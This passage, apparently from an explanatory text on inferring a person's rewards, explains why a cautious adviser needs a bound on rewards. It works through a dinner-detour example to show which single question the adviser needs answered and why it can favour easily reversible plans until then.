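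A cautious adviser must also assume some limit on the possible rewards, or it could never recommend anything that made a difference. If dinner could be worth any amount, positive or negative, the detour could be arbitrarily bad. More generally, when γ̂ and γₑ differ, any policy that changes how often a person reaches some state could be arbitrarily worse than their present behaviour, because some shaped reward function fits everything the observer has seen and heavily penalises the change.

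With a limit, the adviser can calculate which further information would be useful. The detour is better than going straight home when 1 + 0.4D is more than 2, which means dinner must be worth more than 2.5. To give the right advice, the adviser needs to know only whether dinner is worth more than 1.25 times as much as going straight home, not the driver's whole reward function. Until the driver answers that question, the adviser can favour plans that are easy to reverse, such as trying the shop for one evening before paying for a month of dinners.
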